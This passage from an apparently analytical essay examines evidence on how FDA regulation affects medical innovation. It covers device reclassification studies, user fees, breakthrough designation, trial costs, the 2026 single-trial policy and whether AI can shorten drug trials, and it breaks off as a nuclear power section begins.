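Comparing approval dates between countries misses any delay the countries share. If the FDA and the EMA both insist on a five-year trial when three years would have been enough, patients in the US and the EU wait two extra years, but the approval dates match and the measured lag is zero. This is a realistic problem because companies often use the same pivotal trials for both agencies. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* (Lau and Seifert, 2025) cites a study of 107 applications in which the two agencies reached the same decision more than 90% of the time.

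The lag studies are therefore good evidence about slow review, which the United States largely fixed without repealing the 1962 law. They reveal much less about the burden of producing the evidence that regulators require. Even in 1976, when reviews took two and a half years, the trials before them took about six years.

Approval dates also don't reflect research that a regulator stops. According to Wardell, an FDA official blocked the drug company Squibb in 1969 from testing whether aspirin prevented further heart attacks. The agency kept asking for more data and animal studies, and Squibb gave up. The government began its own $16 million trial five years later. No measure of the drug lag includes this delay, because aspirin was already on sale everywhere.

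## Rule changes that hit some products and not others: medical devices, user fees and fast-track reviews

The 1962 law covered every new drug, so economists had to compare American drugs with earlier ones or with British ones. Since then, the FDA has sometimes relaxed its rules for some products while similar products stayed under the old rules. The unaffected products are a better comparison because they face the same economy and state of science in the same years.

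Suppose inventors file 10 patents a year on each of two kinds of medical device, and the FDA then relaxes the rules for one kind. A few years later inventors file 22 patents a year on that kind and 14 on the other. A before-and-after study would attribute all 12 extra patents to the change. A difference-in-differences study subtracts the 4 that the other kind also gained:

(22 − 10) − (14 − 10) = 8.

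This is correct only if both kinds would otherwise have grown by the same amount. Researchers cannot observe that, but they can check whether the two moved together before the change. The method also fails if inventors switch from one kind to the other. If 2 of the 22 patents came from inventors who would otherwise have worked on the second kind, both kinds would have reached 16 without the change. The change then added 6 patents to the first kind and took 2 from the second, for a net gain of 4, half the method's estimate.

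### Three classes of device

Congress extended the FDA's authority over medical devices in 1976. The agency assigns each type of device to one of three classes according to risk.

| Class | Example | Usual requirement before sale | Average cost of meeting it | Share of device types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (low risk) | Tongue depressor | Register the factory | Small | 41% |
| II (moderate risk) | Daily-wear soft contact lens | Show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale | $24 million | 56% |
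| III (high risk) | Extended-wear soft contact lens | Prove safety and effectiveness, usually with clinical trials | $75 million | 2% |

The costs come from a survey of 204 mostly young companies, which may have had reasons to exaggerate them.

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied device types that the FDA moved to a lower class. Twelve types went from Class III to Class II, including soft contact lenses, spinal fusion devices and digital mammography machines. A larger group, including hospital beds and ventilator tubing, went from Class II to Class I in 1996 and 1998.

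The comparison would be misleading if the FDA relaxed its rules just as a technology was about to take off. Rogers therefore left out changes that companies had petitioned for. Patents on those devices jumped in the year of the announcement, which suggests that companies petitioned when they had something ready. The FDA's own decisions mostly followed bureaucratic timetables. The agency took about ten years to reclassify contact lenses, because much of the evidence was in companies' confidential applications. When it moved devices to Class I in 1996, it used a score based largely on reported deaths and injuries and did not publish the cutoff.

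Rogers matched each reclassified type of device with the two most similar types that the FDA never reclassified. For the results on innovation, he chose types with about the same number of patents and new companies over the previous five years. For those leaving Class III, he also used the number of FDA submissions. He repeated the analysis with devices for similar illnesses, for example comparing daily-wear lenses with extended-wear lenses, and with devices that the FDA reclassified later. The reclassified and matched devices had followed similar trends in the decade before the change.

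These are Rogers's main estimates with the matched devices as the comparison:

| Yearly figure for each type of device | Average before | Estimated change | Change in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Class III to Class II** | | | |
| Patents | 8.25 | +11.6 | +141% |
| New devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 | +3.0 | +316% |
| Companies submitting their first device | 0.07 | +0.42 | +600% |
| Reported hospitalisations | 0.25 | +3.0 | About +1,200% |
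| **Class II to Class I** | | | |
| Patents | 16.5 | +10.4 (not statistically significant) | +63% |
| Companies new to patenting in that type | 7.5 | +5.4 | +72% |
| Reported hospitalisations | 0.14 | −1.8 | See below |

### Leaving the strictest class

The percentages are large partly because the starting numbers were small. The 600% rise in new companies means the twelve types together attracted about six a year instead of one. Submissions rose from about one a year per type to about four. These are still big changes for the companies and patients affected. The other two comparison groups gave similar or larger estimates.

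Submissions jumped at once, while patents rose gradually over several years. Rogers thinks the early submissions included products that companies had shelved because approval cost too much, and products already on sale in Europe. The strict rules had therefore delayed some existing inventions, and the later rise in patents suggests that they had also discouraged new research. The new patents also received more citations from other patents and had higher stock-market valuations. One contact-lens patent connected with the Acuvue brand was worth an estimated $930 million.

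Rogers found patents by searching for words from the FDA's descriptions of each device, which also turned up patents on some drugs and other related technologies. When he used a language model to remove patents that did not describe a medical device, the increase shrank by about a third but remained large.

Companies with the least experience with FDA review increased their submissions by about 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced. This supports the idea that complicated rules protect established firms.

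The safety results are less reassuring than the paper's summary, which reports no increase in severe adverse events. Measured against the matched devices, reported hospitalisations rose from one every four years for each device type to about three a year, a statistically significant rise. Measured against the other comparison groups, the rise was about as large but not statistically significant. Hospitalisations may have risen because many more patients were using the devices. Rogers could link too few of these devices to insurance claims to calculate a rate per patient, so it is unknown whether they became less safe.

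### Leaving review altogether

The move from Class II to Class I had a smaller effect on innovation. The rise in patents was significant with the other two comparison groups but not with the matched devices. It also disappeared when Rogers counted only patents in the main medical category and excluded drugs.

Rogers reports that prices of outpatient procedures that used the devices fell by 32%, but his estimate is a fall of 0.32 in the logarithm of the price, which is a fall of 27%. He used a language model to match procedures to the devices they depended on, and this linked only 15 device types. When he used links made by professional medical coders, which covered 48 types, the fall was about 13%. More competition probably reduced prices, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

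Surprisingly, reported injuries fell after the FDA stopped reviewing these devices. Rogers estimates that hospitalisations were 61 to 71% lower than they would otherwise have been. In an earlier presentation, Rogers estimated a 25% fall in severe events.

In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, Fiedler, a health economist at the Brookings Institution, raised a serious objection to an earlier draft of that paper. The estimated fall in hospitalisations was 1.8 a year, but the average before the change was only 0.14. Hospitalisations can't fall below zero, so most of the effect must come from a rise in reports about the comparison devices. Fiedler pointed out that the FDA's database began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, the year of the first large group of moves to Class I.

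Better reporting can make a device look as if it has become safer when it hasn't. Suppose a reclassified device causes one hospitalisation a year and its comparison device causes three, but the database records only a tenth of them, or 0.1 and 0.3. If manufacturers then start reporting every case, the figures rise by 0.9 and 2.7, so the method produces an estimate of 1.8 fewer hospitalisations a year, although neither device has changed. The FDA chose devices for Class I partly because it thought them safer, so this could easily have happened.

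In the current version, Rogers replies that reports from people other than manufacturers also show a fall. This is his best evidence, because the 1996 change did not affect those reports. He also divided injuries by the number of procedures, which corrects for how much the devices were used but not for how completely companies reported injuries. Recalls of the reclassified devices eventually fell to about half the level of the comparison devices, but the recall data begin only in 2000, so he could not compare recalls before and after the change.

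### Lawsuits in place of review

Rogers's main explanation for the fall in injuries is product liability. In the early 1990s, courts often protected a company from injury claims if the FDA had cleared its device. Class I devices have no clearance, so their makers lost that defence and had more reason to prevent injuries. The threat of a lawsuit is weaker for a small company, which can go bankrupt instead of paying. Consistent with this, injuries fell less among small companies, and the chance that a large company filed a patent mentioning safety more than doubled.

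In 2015 the FDA moved more than 200 more device types to Class I. Most of them had already lost their legal protection, so liability hardly changed. Reported injuries hardly changed either. Rogers takes this as evidence that liability caused the earlier improvement, but it fits Fiedler's explanation equally well, because by 2015 manufacturers had been reporting for nearly twenty years.

In 1996 the Supreme Court weakened the legal protection of Class II devices generally. The comparison devices that stayed in Class II therefore lost much of their protection at about the same time as the reclassified ones, which makes it harder to attribute the difference between the two groups to lawsuits.

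Liability also costs device makers up to 3.8% of their revenue, according to an estimate Rogers cites, and makers of small aircraft have blamed lawsuits for their industry's decline. The 2015 change, which removed review without adding liability, attracted about five more new companies a year for each type of device, compared with about one more a year in the first two years after the changes of the 1990s.

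### Which devices could safely move?

Rogers also compared device types by age. After a move from Class III to Class II, the share of reports that were serious tended to rise for newer types and fall for older ones. The estimated effect was zero at about 30 years for these moves and at about 63 years for moves to Class I. More than 80% of Class III types and a quarter of Class II types are older than these thresholds, so Rogers suggests that many could move down safely.

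Engineers plausibly learn over time how a device fails, but the thresholds are rough. The first is based on fewer than 30 device types, and a language model supplied many of the invention dates. A device may also stay in Class III for 40 years because it is still dangerous. Fiedler thinks the results for Class III probably don't generalise, because the devices the FDA moved out differ greatly from the ones it kept there.

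Rogers estimates that each reclassification is worth about $53 million a year, based on the value of the additional patents. Fiedler had questioned an earlier calculation of this kind because it might not subtract research costs properly, or account for the value that new patents take from existing ones.

### The first device of its kind

These studies concern established types of device. In *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, Stern (2017) examined high-risk devices and found that the first company to introduce a new type spent 7.2 months longer in review than the companies that followed, or about a third longer. That implies about 28 months for the first company and 21 for later ones. Earlier studies of drugs, by contrast, had found that the first company had an advantage.

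Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel a device's technology was. The main problem seems to have been that neither the FDA nor the company knew what evidence would be enough. Approval times for later companies fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months, after the FDA published guidance on nine types of device, according to *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, a summary of the research from Smith School of Business. Some of that improvement may have come from the agency's growing experience, since it can write guidance only after it has learned how to judge a device.

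First entrants were 25 to 52% less likely than followers to be short of money. A small company may sensibly wait for a larger one to go through the first review, but if every company waits, the new type of device will be delayed or never reach the market.

### What testing is worth

Patients are not always worse off with fewer products. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) covers coronary stents from 2004 to 2013. Stents are small tubes that hold heart arteries open. European rules required evidence that a stent was safe, while American rules also required evidence that it was effective, which usually meant a large trial.

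European doctors could choose from 39 stents on average, and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier. Of the products sold in Europe, 81% never reached the United States, but these made up only 23% of the stents that European doctors used. Researchers had published a trial for 20% of the stents sold only in Europe, with an average of 280 patients, and for 85% of those with American approval, with an average of 1,313.

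Grennan and Town could tell whether doctors valued the extra evidence, because European doctors were already using some stents that were still in American trials. As the trials went on, those doctors used the stents more, and their use became steadier. Neither happened with stents that were not in American trials. The doctors apparently learned from the trials and hardly at all from using the stents.

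Grennan and Town used these data to build a model that weighs the value of better information against the cost of trials and delay. The combined benefit to patients and companies was highest when trials lasted 16 to 17 months longer than European rules required. The American rules were statistically indistinguishable from this optimum. Europeans also benefited from the stricter American rules, and would have lost 6.4% of the benefit they got from stents if the United States had required no more testing than Europe did.

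This is some of the best evidence that a strict rule can do more good than harm, but it only partly accounts for the harm to innovation. A company that expects a long trial may never start developing a stent. Grennan and Town did not fully model this decision, but tried simpler assumptions about how many companies would enter the market. They also found that European patients' gains from stents grew by 10% over the period because doctors had more stents to choose from, not because the average new stent was better. The stricter American rules left doctors there with fewer choices.

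Collecting better data after approval could reduce the conflict. In an extreme case, where doctors learned as much from ordinary use as from trials and at no extra cost, total benefit in the model rose by 15 to 18%. In a summary for LSE, Grennan and Town warn against carelessly applying the stent results to other products.

The European Union tightened its medical device rules in 2017. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a 2026 review, reports that until recently most of the evidence that the rules harmed innovation came from companies' own statements.

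The American findings are compatible, because a trial is more useful when people know less about the product. Rogers studied devices that doctors had used for decades, while Grennan and Town studied new stents whose quality was uncertain.

### User fees for drugs

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 introduced the fees that helped the FDA speed up its reviews. In return for the fees, the agency promised faster decisions. The fee for one application rose from $100,000 in 1993 to about $2.4 million in 2016, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review for emergency doctors. The median review time fell from 26.6 months before the act to 9.9 months after further changes in 2012, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*.

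The act covered new drugs in general, so there is no good comparison group of unaffected drugs. The evidence that it shortened reviews is still convincing, because the fees paid for reviewers, and review times fell quickly. The effect on research is much less certain. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that the act was worth $11 billion to $13 billion to drug companies, which increased the reward for innovation, but they did not measure whether companies did more research as a result. Research spending kept growing after 1992, but it had already been growing quickly for decades.

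Critics feared that hurried reviewers would approve dangerous drugs. The share of applications that the FDA eventually approved rose from 60% in the early 1990s to 80% by 2000, which could mean lower standards or better applications. Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs saved 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their extreme upper limit on the harm was about 56,000 years of life, which counted all the damage done by drugs submitted under the act and later withdrawn for safety reasons. A later estimate by Philipson and Sun put the benefits at $18 billion to $31 billion and the cost in safety at no more than $16.6 billion.

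That upper limit was almost certainly too low. It relied on reports that doctors, patients and companies had sent to the FDA, which miss most injuries. The reports attributed 1,349 deaths to the painkiller Vioxx, the most important of the withdrawn drugs, which was on sale from 1999 to 2004. David Graham, a safety researcher at the FDA, and his colleagues used medical records to estimate that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease. If 44% of these were fatal, as they assumed, between 39,000 and 62,000 people died. At about 16 years of life lost per death, the total is 630,000 to 1 million years, several times the estimated benefit of the act.

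But the FDA might well have approved Vioxx after a slower review too, so it would be wrong to blame the act for every death from the drug. If a slower review had delayed Vioxx by a year and the company had still withdrawn it in 2004, that would have saved about 125,000 to 200,000 years of life, roughly a fifth of the total lost. On this rough estimate, the harm from faster review of Vioxx alone was similar in size to the benefits of faster review for all drugs. Whether the benefits outweighed the harm therefore depends mostly on whether a longer review would have found the danger, which can't be determined from either calculation.

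### The breakthrough designation

In 2012 Congress created the breakthrough therapy designation for drugs that treat serious conditions and seem, from early evidence, much better than existing treatments. Senior FDA staff advise the company on how to design its trials, and they may review parts of the application before the rest is ready. The legal standard for approval stays the same.

Chandra, Kao and colleagues (2026), one of whom works at the FDA, found in *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* that the breakthrough designation shortened clinical development by 23%. Simply comparing these drugs with others would be misleading, because the FDA selects the most promising ones. The researchers therefore matched both breakthrough and ordinary drugs to similar drugs from before 2012, then compared how development times had changed in the two groups.

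The time saved in the last phase of trials alone was worth more than $5 million per drug, according to Chandra and colleagues. That figure excludes the value of earlier sales and the benefit to patients. Inexperienced companies gained the most, and the trials became simpler. Like Stern's results, this suggests that companies lose time because they don't know what the FDA will accept. The FDA can prevent some of that delay by advising companies, without any change in the law.

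The estimate could still be too high. A drug with very strong early results needs a smaller trial to show that it works. If the matching did not fully capture how good those results were, part of the 23% is due to the drugs themselves.

Earlier studies disagreed about whether faster review leads to more adverse events. A popular new drug produces more reports simply because more people take it, so Chandra and colleagues calculated adverse events per patient. They found that the rate was no higher for breakthrough drugs than for similar drugs. But they also relied on reported events, so they could have missed a rare harm that doctors failed to recognise or report.

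### Why the results can't be scaled up to Eroom's law

Most of these studies look at products for which the FDA had good reason to relax its rules or move faster. It had years of experience with the reclassified devices, and the breakthrough drugs had unusually good early results. Relaxing the rules for a new drug with ordinary early results could have a very different effect on innovation and safety.

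The device studies also measure output, not productivity. Rogers shows that patents and submissions rose, but not how much more companies spent on them. If spending rose as fast as submissions, the number of devices per research dollar did not change. Some of any extra spending may also have come from research on other products. Rogers found no decline in closely related devices, but investors could have moved money from almost any other field.

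Even if drugs responded as strongly as devices and research budgets stayed fixed, the effect would be much smaller than the decline described by Eroom's law. The number of new drugs per dollar halved nearly seven times between 1950 and 2010. A fourfold rise, like the one in submissions after devices left Class III, would reverse two of those halvings. A 23% saving in development time, if it cut costs by the same proportion, would reverse less than half of one halving.

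Difference-in-differences also cannot detect trends that affect equally the products subject to a rule change and those that are not, and Eroom's law describes a decline across the whole drug industry. If the FDA had demanded slightly larger trials for every drug each year, both groups would have slowed down together, and comparing them would not have shown the slowdown.

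## What trials cost, what happens when they are shortened, and whether AI changes the bottleneck

Spending records can help measure a burden that grew for every drug at once, because they list the cost of testing drugs in people separately from other research costs.

### Why estimates of drug costs differ

Most of the cost of an approved drug comes from failed drugs and the return investors could have earned elsewhere. In *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that developing the approved drug itself costs $173 million on average. Including spending on failed drugs raises the total to $516 million per approval, and including the forgone return, known as the cost of capital, raises it to $879 million.

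Other estimates are higher. One of the newest comes from Mulcahy and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*.

| Estimate | Data | Average cost per approved drug |
|---|---|---|
| DiMasi and colleagues | Confidential records of ten large companies | $2.6 billion |
| Wouters and colleagues | Public accounts for 63 drugs, mostly from smaller companies | $1.3 billion |
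| Sertkaya and colleagues | Typical trial costs and success rates | $879 million |
| Mulcahy and colleagues | Trials of 38 drugs approved in 2019 | $1.3 billion |

(All four include failures and the cost of capital. The first is in 2013 dollars and equals about $2.8 billion in 2018 dollars.)

Small differences in the assumed success rate have a large effect on the estimated cost per successful drug. If testing one drug costs $100 million and 12% of drugs succeed, each success costs $833 million, compared with $714 million if 14% succeed. A few very expensive drugs also pull up the averages. Mulcahy and colleagues found a median of $708 million and an average of $1.3 billion, which fell to $950 million when they left out two drugs.

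At a 10% annual cost of capital, a two-year delay adds 21% to the capitalised cost of money already spent (1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21). If a company had already spent everything in Sertkaya's estimate, the delay would raise the total from $879 million to about $1.06 billion. The same delay early in development would add much less, because the company would have spent little by then.

### What companies would spend anyway

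Nobody has measured how much of these costs is due to regulation, but DiMasi's estimate suggests a rough limit. In it, human trials account for 57% of the total and earlier research for 43%. If regulation were responsible for half the cost of trials, removing that half would reduce the cost of a drug by about 29%. Eroom's law covers nearly seven halvings, and this saving would reverse about half of one. The saving would be larger if drugs also reached the market sooner, and the calculation leaves out the animal tests that regulators require.

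Half may be too low for the largest trials. When European rules did not require proof that a stent worked, most makers published no trial, and sellers of dietary supplements seldom run large ones. Drugs differ because insurers pay for most of them and can demand evidence. Germany's health system, for example, compares new drugs with existing treatments before it settles on a price. But insurers can ask for a trial because companies already have to run one, and it's hard to know how much evidence insurers would get if companies didn't.

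Many late-stage trials also show that a drug is not worth selling. *Can AI make clinical trials better?* (2025) cites a study of 640 Phase 3 trials in which 54% failed, 57% of them because the drug was not effective enough and 17% because of safety problems. Without the trials, companies would have saved money but sold some of those drugs.

Some of the burden comes from companies misunderstanding the requirements. The FDA (2026) says that some companies submit more manufacturing data than a first human trial requires, and that submitting only what is necessary could save 6 to 12 months.

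### Cancers with long and short trials

A long trial can also deter a company from starting a project, and cost records would not show this. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, looked for these missing projects in cancer. They could not observe how long projects that were never started would have taken, so they used patients' survival time as a proxy. Researchers can show that a drug extends life only after enough patients have died, which takes longer when patients live longer.

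One prostate cancer trial published in 2011 enrolled patients whose cancer had spread and took 3 years. A private company paid for it. Another trial published that year enrolled patients with early disease and took 18 years, and the government's National Cancer Institute paid for it.

Researchers divided patients into 201 groups by type and stage of cancer and counted the trials open to each group from 1973 to 2011. Groups with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had about 8.7% fewer trials. Only about 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer, while more than 17,000 enrolled patients whose cancer had come back.

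Early cancers might have fewer trials simply because they are harder to study or because surgery often cures them. We can check this with blood cancers, because the FDA has long accepted blood counts and similar measures as surrogate endpoints for them, so a trial can be short even if patients live for years. Surrogate endpoints supported 92% of approvals for blood cancers in the sample and 53% for other cancers.

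Blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate, or 59 to 78% more after adjusting for market size. The difference was close to zero for the deadliest cancers, where a surrogate endpoint saves little time, and it grew as survival improved. This is good evidence that trial length matters, because if blood cancers were just easier to study, they should have had more trials at every survival rate. Budish and colleagues estimate from this comparison that bringing a drug to market one year sooner raises research investment by 7 to 23%.

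The 112% figure is a count of trials. Teslo misreports it as extra private investment, but public bodies paid for about three-quarters of the trials with a known sponsor. Blood cancers could also differ from other cancers in some way that matters only when patients live long. For example, researchers can take repeated blood samples for years, but repeatedly sampling a lung tumour is much harder.

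Patents are part of the explanation too. For each year of trials, American law restores only half a year of patent time, up to a total of five years, and the extension cannot leave more than 14 years of protection after approval. Two more years of testing therefore shorten the period of protected sales by at least one year. Consistent with this, a 10-point rise in the survival rate went with 13% fewer private trials but only 8.6% fewer public ones. All six drugs that the FDA had approved to prevent cancer relied on surrogate endpoints or on publicly funded trials. Starting the patent term at approval could correct some of this without changing what the FDA requires.

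Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of long drug development times. The estimate assumes that survival for other cancers would have improved as it did for blood cancers if companies could have used equally good surrogate endpoints, which may not exist. Shorter trials would increase both research spending and approvals, so the number of drugs approved per dollar might not reflect much of the benefit.

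### Osteoporosis: good drugs and too few trials

Companies are developing few drugs for osteoporosis even though laboratory tests for it are good, which suggests that bad tests are not the main obstacle to new drugs. Osteoporosis weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. Removing a rat's ovaries causes similar bone loss, and the rat's response to a drug predicts a patient's response well. Teslo reports that 83.7% of Phase 3 trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with 57.8% for all diseases. (The FDA's rough figure for all diseases is only 25 to 30%.) Yet companies have only two osteoporosis drugs in late-stage development.

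Teslo blames the trials, in which a company has to show that its drug prevents fractures. Because fractures are infrequent and depend partly on whether patients fall, a trial needs 10,000 to 16,000 people, takes three to five years, and costs $500 million to $1 billion. With a success rate of 83.7%, Phase 3 alone costs $600 million to $1.2 billion per successful drug. Even a laboratory test that screened out every drug that would fail Phase 3 would save only about 16% of that.

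But osteoporosis also has the "better than the Beatles" problem, because cheap generic drugs already prevent many fractures. Several of the approved drugs belong to the same chemical family, so the success rate may also be high partly because later drugs were similar to earlier ones.

Researchers spent 12 years trying to qualify bone density, which a scan can measure, as a surrogate endpoint. Teslo attributes the delay to companies keeping their trial data separate, weak incentives to pay for work that helps everyone, and an opaque regulatory process. If investment recovers once companies can use bone density, trial length was probably the main obstacle; otherwise, cheap generics are the more likely cause.

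### What made the Covid trials fast

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, and the FDA authorised the first vaccine, made by Pfizer, that December. Part of this speed came from relaxed procedures. The FDA authorised the vaccine for emergency use three weeks after Pfizer applied and gave it full approval in August 2021, so the emergency route brought it to the public about eight months sooner.

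The FDA still relied on large trials. Pfizer's included more than 43,000 people, and the agency wanted at least two months of safety data after the last dose for half of them. The trial finished quickly because Covid was widespread. A vaccine trial ends when enough participants have fallen ill, and Pfizer's main analysis had 170 cases, 162 of them in the placebo group. If infection had been a tenth as common, the same trial would have taken about ten times as long to reach 170 cases. The only rule change that might have made up for that is permission to infect volunteers deliberately.

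Public money removed another delay. Companies normally wait for trial results before they build factories, because most drugs fail. The American government paid for manufacturing in advance and ordered $1.95 billion worth of Pfizer's vaccine before anyone knew whether it worked. It also paid nearly $1 billion towards Moderna's research.

Britain's RECOVERY trial shows how cheap and fast a large trial can be. It began in March 2020 with about £2 million of public funding and tested existing drugs in Covid-19 patients at more than 170 hospitals. Doctors filled in short forms, and the main outcome was whether a patient died within 28 days. By June, the researchers had found that dexamethasone, an inexpensive steroid, reduced the death rate among patients on ventilators from 41% to 29%.

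British authorities approved the trial within days, so it could enrol patients during the first wave. But it also benefited from a national health service, thousands of patients in the same few weeks, drugs with known side effects and an outcome that could be measured within a month. An osteoporosis trial could use the same short forms and hospital network, but its results would take longer because the disease progresses more slowly.

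RECOVERY also showed the danger of skipping trials. The FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for emergency use against Covid in March 2020 on weak evidence. RECOVERY found no benefit, and the FDA withdrew its authorisation in June.

In *Peltzman Revisited* (2022), the economist Casey Mulligan concluded that the faster approval of Covid vaccines had unprecedented net benefits because it helped the whole economy as well as people's health. He argues that ordinary cost-benefit studies also miss a harm of delay, since people waiting for an approved treatment turn to unproven ones the FDA does not control. Mulligan had worked for the administration that sped up the vaccines, but it is hard to dispute that approving them sooner had large benefits. Covid was killing about 3,000 Americans a day in January 2021. If a widely used vaccine could prevent half of those deaths, each month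 of delay would have meant about 45,000 more deaths. This estimate doesn't apply to ordinary drugs, and the vaccines also needed money and factories, so approval alone did not create the benefit.

### One pivotal trial instead of two

The FDA's February 2026 move to one pivotal trial by default made less difference than its leaders, Prasad and Makary, claimed. They predicted a "surge in drug development", but one trial had often been enough already. BioPharma Dive reports that more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 had a single pivotal trial. Kaplan (2026) found in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* that, from 2017, approvals were most commonly based on one study.

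Prasad and Makary put the cost of a trial at $30 million to $150 million. With a 58% success rate in Phase 3, a company that runs both trials at once pays for about 1.7 extra trials per approved drug, so dropping the second trial would save about $50 million to $260 million. About half of new drugs already needed only one trial, so the average saving is at most $25 million to $130 million. Before the cost of capital, that is 3 to 15% of Sertkaya's $879 million. The saving would be about twice as large with the FDA's lower success rate. BioCentury's *FDA’s prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026) also expresses doubt that a surge will follow.

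A single trial need not provide weaker evidence than two. One trial nearly twice the usual size could screen out useless drugs as reliably as two trials of the usual size, and an effective drug would pass 90% of the time instead of 81%. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, said in *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) that many of the large heart trials he worked on essentially met the two-trial standard in this way. But such a trial needs almost as many patients as two. It also lacks a replication by different doctors at different hospitals, which can expose mistakes that a larger sample would repeat.

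Prasad and Makary cite imatinib as an example of other evidence replacing the second trial. The FDA approved this leukaemia drug in 2001 because it restored patients' blood counts, and it later reduced deaths across the country. Imatinib worked so well that modest trials were enough, but most new drugs don't work nearly as well. Prasad and Makary would still require a second trial for some drugs, for instance if nobody is sure how the drug works.

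Many objections concerned how the FDA made the decision. Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, asked whether the two men had consulted anyone, and feared that unpredictability would deter investors. Richard Pazdur, who had led the agency's cancer centre for years, said the policy and the way it became public were among his reasons for leaving. An industry expert told Al-Faruque that companies still could not tell when the FDA would want two trials.

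The draft guidance that followed in June clarifies part of this. According to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a company will generally need either a "highly persuasive" trial or "strong" supporting evidence. The firm thinks this requirement is new, but that the draft mostly describes existing practice. Arnold & Porter notes that in the draft the FDA also prefers outcomes that matter directly to patients over surrogate endpoints. Applying that preference strictly could lengthen trials for slowly progressing diseases and undo some of the saving from dropping the second trial.

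Companies that sell worldwide may need the second trial anyway. The European Medicines Agency has accepted single trials since 2001, but only if they are exceptionally convincing. In September 2026 its leaders argued against a "rigid, default position", according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* (2026).

Public comments on the draft closed on 22 September 2026, and it was still a draft in early December. The FDA disowned some of Makary's journal articles in July, but the one-trial article was not among those RAPS listed. The policy's future depends partly on who leads the agency, and Gardner reports that some analysts expect no permanent commissioner for the rest of Donald Trump's term.

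### Can AI shorten trials?

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggested in an interview that trials might take only a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo replied that Amodei had confused a trial's chance of success with its speed. A better drug is more likely to succeed in a trial, but researchers still have to recruit patients and wait for the disease to progress.

Amodei set out his case more fully in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He writes that drugs now take seven or eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline, partly because regulators assume that most don't work. He expects AI to produce drugs with larger effects, which would need smaller trials.

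The statistics support him on this. In the earlier example of a drug that cut deaths from 20% to 12%, a trial needed about 440 patients in each group. If the drug cut deaths to 4%, the trial would need only about 80 in each. Even osteoporosis trials could shrink. If 2% of untreated patients broke a bone each year, a trial of a drug that prevented every fracture could show that it worked in one year with about 500 patients in each group.

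No drug is likely to do that, though, because people with strong bones also break them in falls. Safety testing also requires a minimum number of patients. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects 1 patient in 1,000, researchers must give the drug to about 3,000 people. The main benefits of a treatment meant to slow ageing may also take decades to appear. Teslo therefore expects better AI to push investment further towards diseases with quick endpoints, as the cancer data would suggest.

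Scannell's work on predictive validity points to another limit, the quality of the tests used to select drugs. AI can propose far more molecules, but extra candidates add little if those tests are poor at predicting what will work in people. An AI system trained mostly on animal and laboratory data may also reproduce the tests' faults. Teslo argues on similar grounds for running more small human trials, whose results could train better models.

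Early clinical results for AI-discovered drugs are encouraging but limited. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 21 of 24 had succeeded in Phase 1, compared with about 70% of drugs in general. In Phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 had succeeded. If their true success rate were one in three, about the usual rate, there would be a 44% chance of at least four successes.

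The best-known example is rentosertib, a drug for the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the protein to target and the molecule. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, published in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. Only about 18 patients took that dose. Insilico says it found the molecule in about 18 months, but it took about three years of human testing to reach this result.

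Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that chemists designed using physics simulations and machine learning, has got further. The drug company Takeda announced in December 2025 that the drug had succeeded in two Phase 3 trials. These results show that computer-designed drugs can pass conventional trials, but not that they can do so faster.

AI could also speed up the trials themselves. Teslo expects it to help with paperwork, finding patients and choosing hospitals, but only modestly unless the rules change too. In April 2026 the FDA announced a pilot program to study the use of AI in early trials, according to Swissinfo.

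Amodei and Teslo agree on more than their exchange suggests. Amodei wants stricter rules for AI itself, but he worries that medical regulators will be too slow. He asks them to decide now what would persuade them to accept AI predictions of toxicity and dose, new surrogate endpoints, and "synthetic" control groups, which replace some placebo patients with existing data. Teslo also wants better surrogate endpoints.

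The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that regulators should check such models against what happens to real patients, not just against other models. For a surrogate endpoint in a slowly progressing disease, this check requires many years of patient data. Old trials could supply some of that data if companies agreed to share it.

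## Nuclear power: what construction records and other countries show

American utilities had to report each reactor's costs to the government, so researchers can compare individual plants. Drug companies' confidential records rarely allow such comparisons. Researchers usually compare overnight costs, meaning what a plant would cost if it could be built at once, with no interest during construction. They divide this by the plant's capacity in kilowatts, because later reactors were larger.

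### The rise in American costs

The figures below come from *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986), a study of 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977. The Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics office, published it.

| Construction began | Plants | Owners' first estimate | Actual overnight cost | Expected months to build | Actual months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
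| 1966–67 | 11 | $298 | $623 | 52 | 91 |
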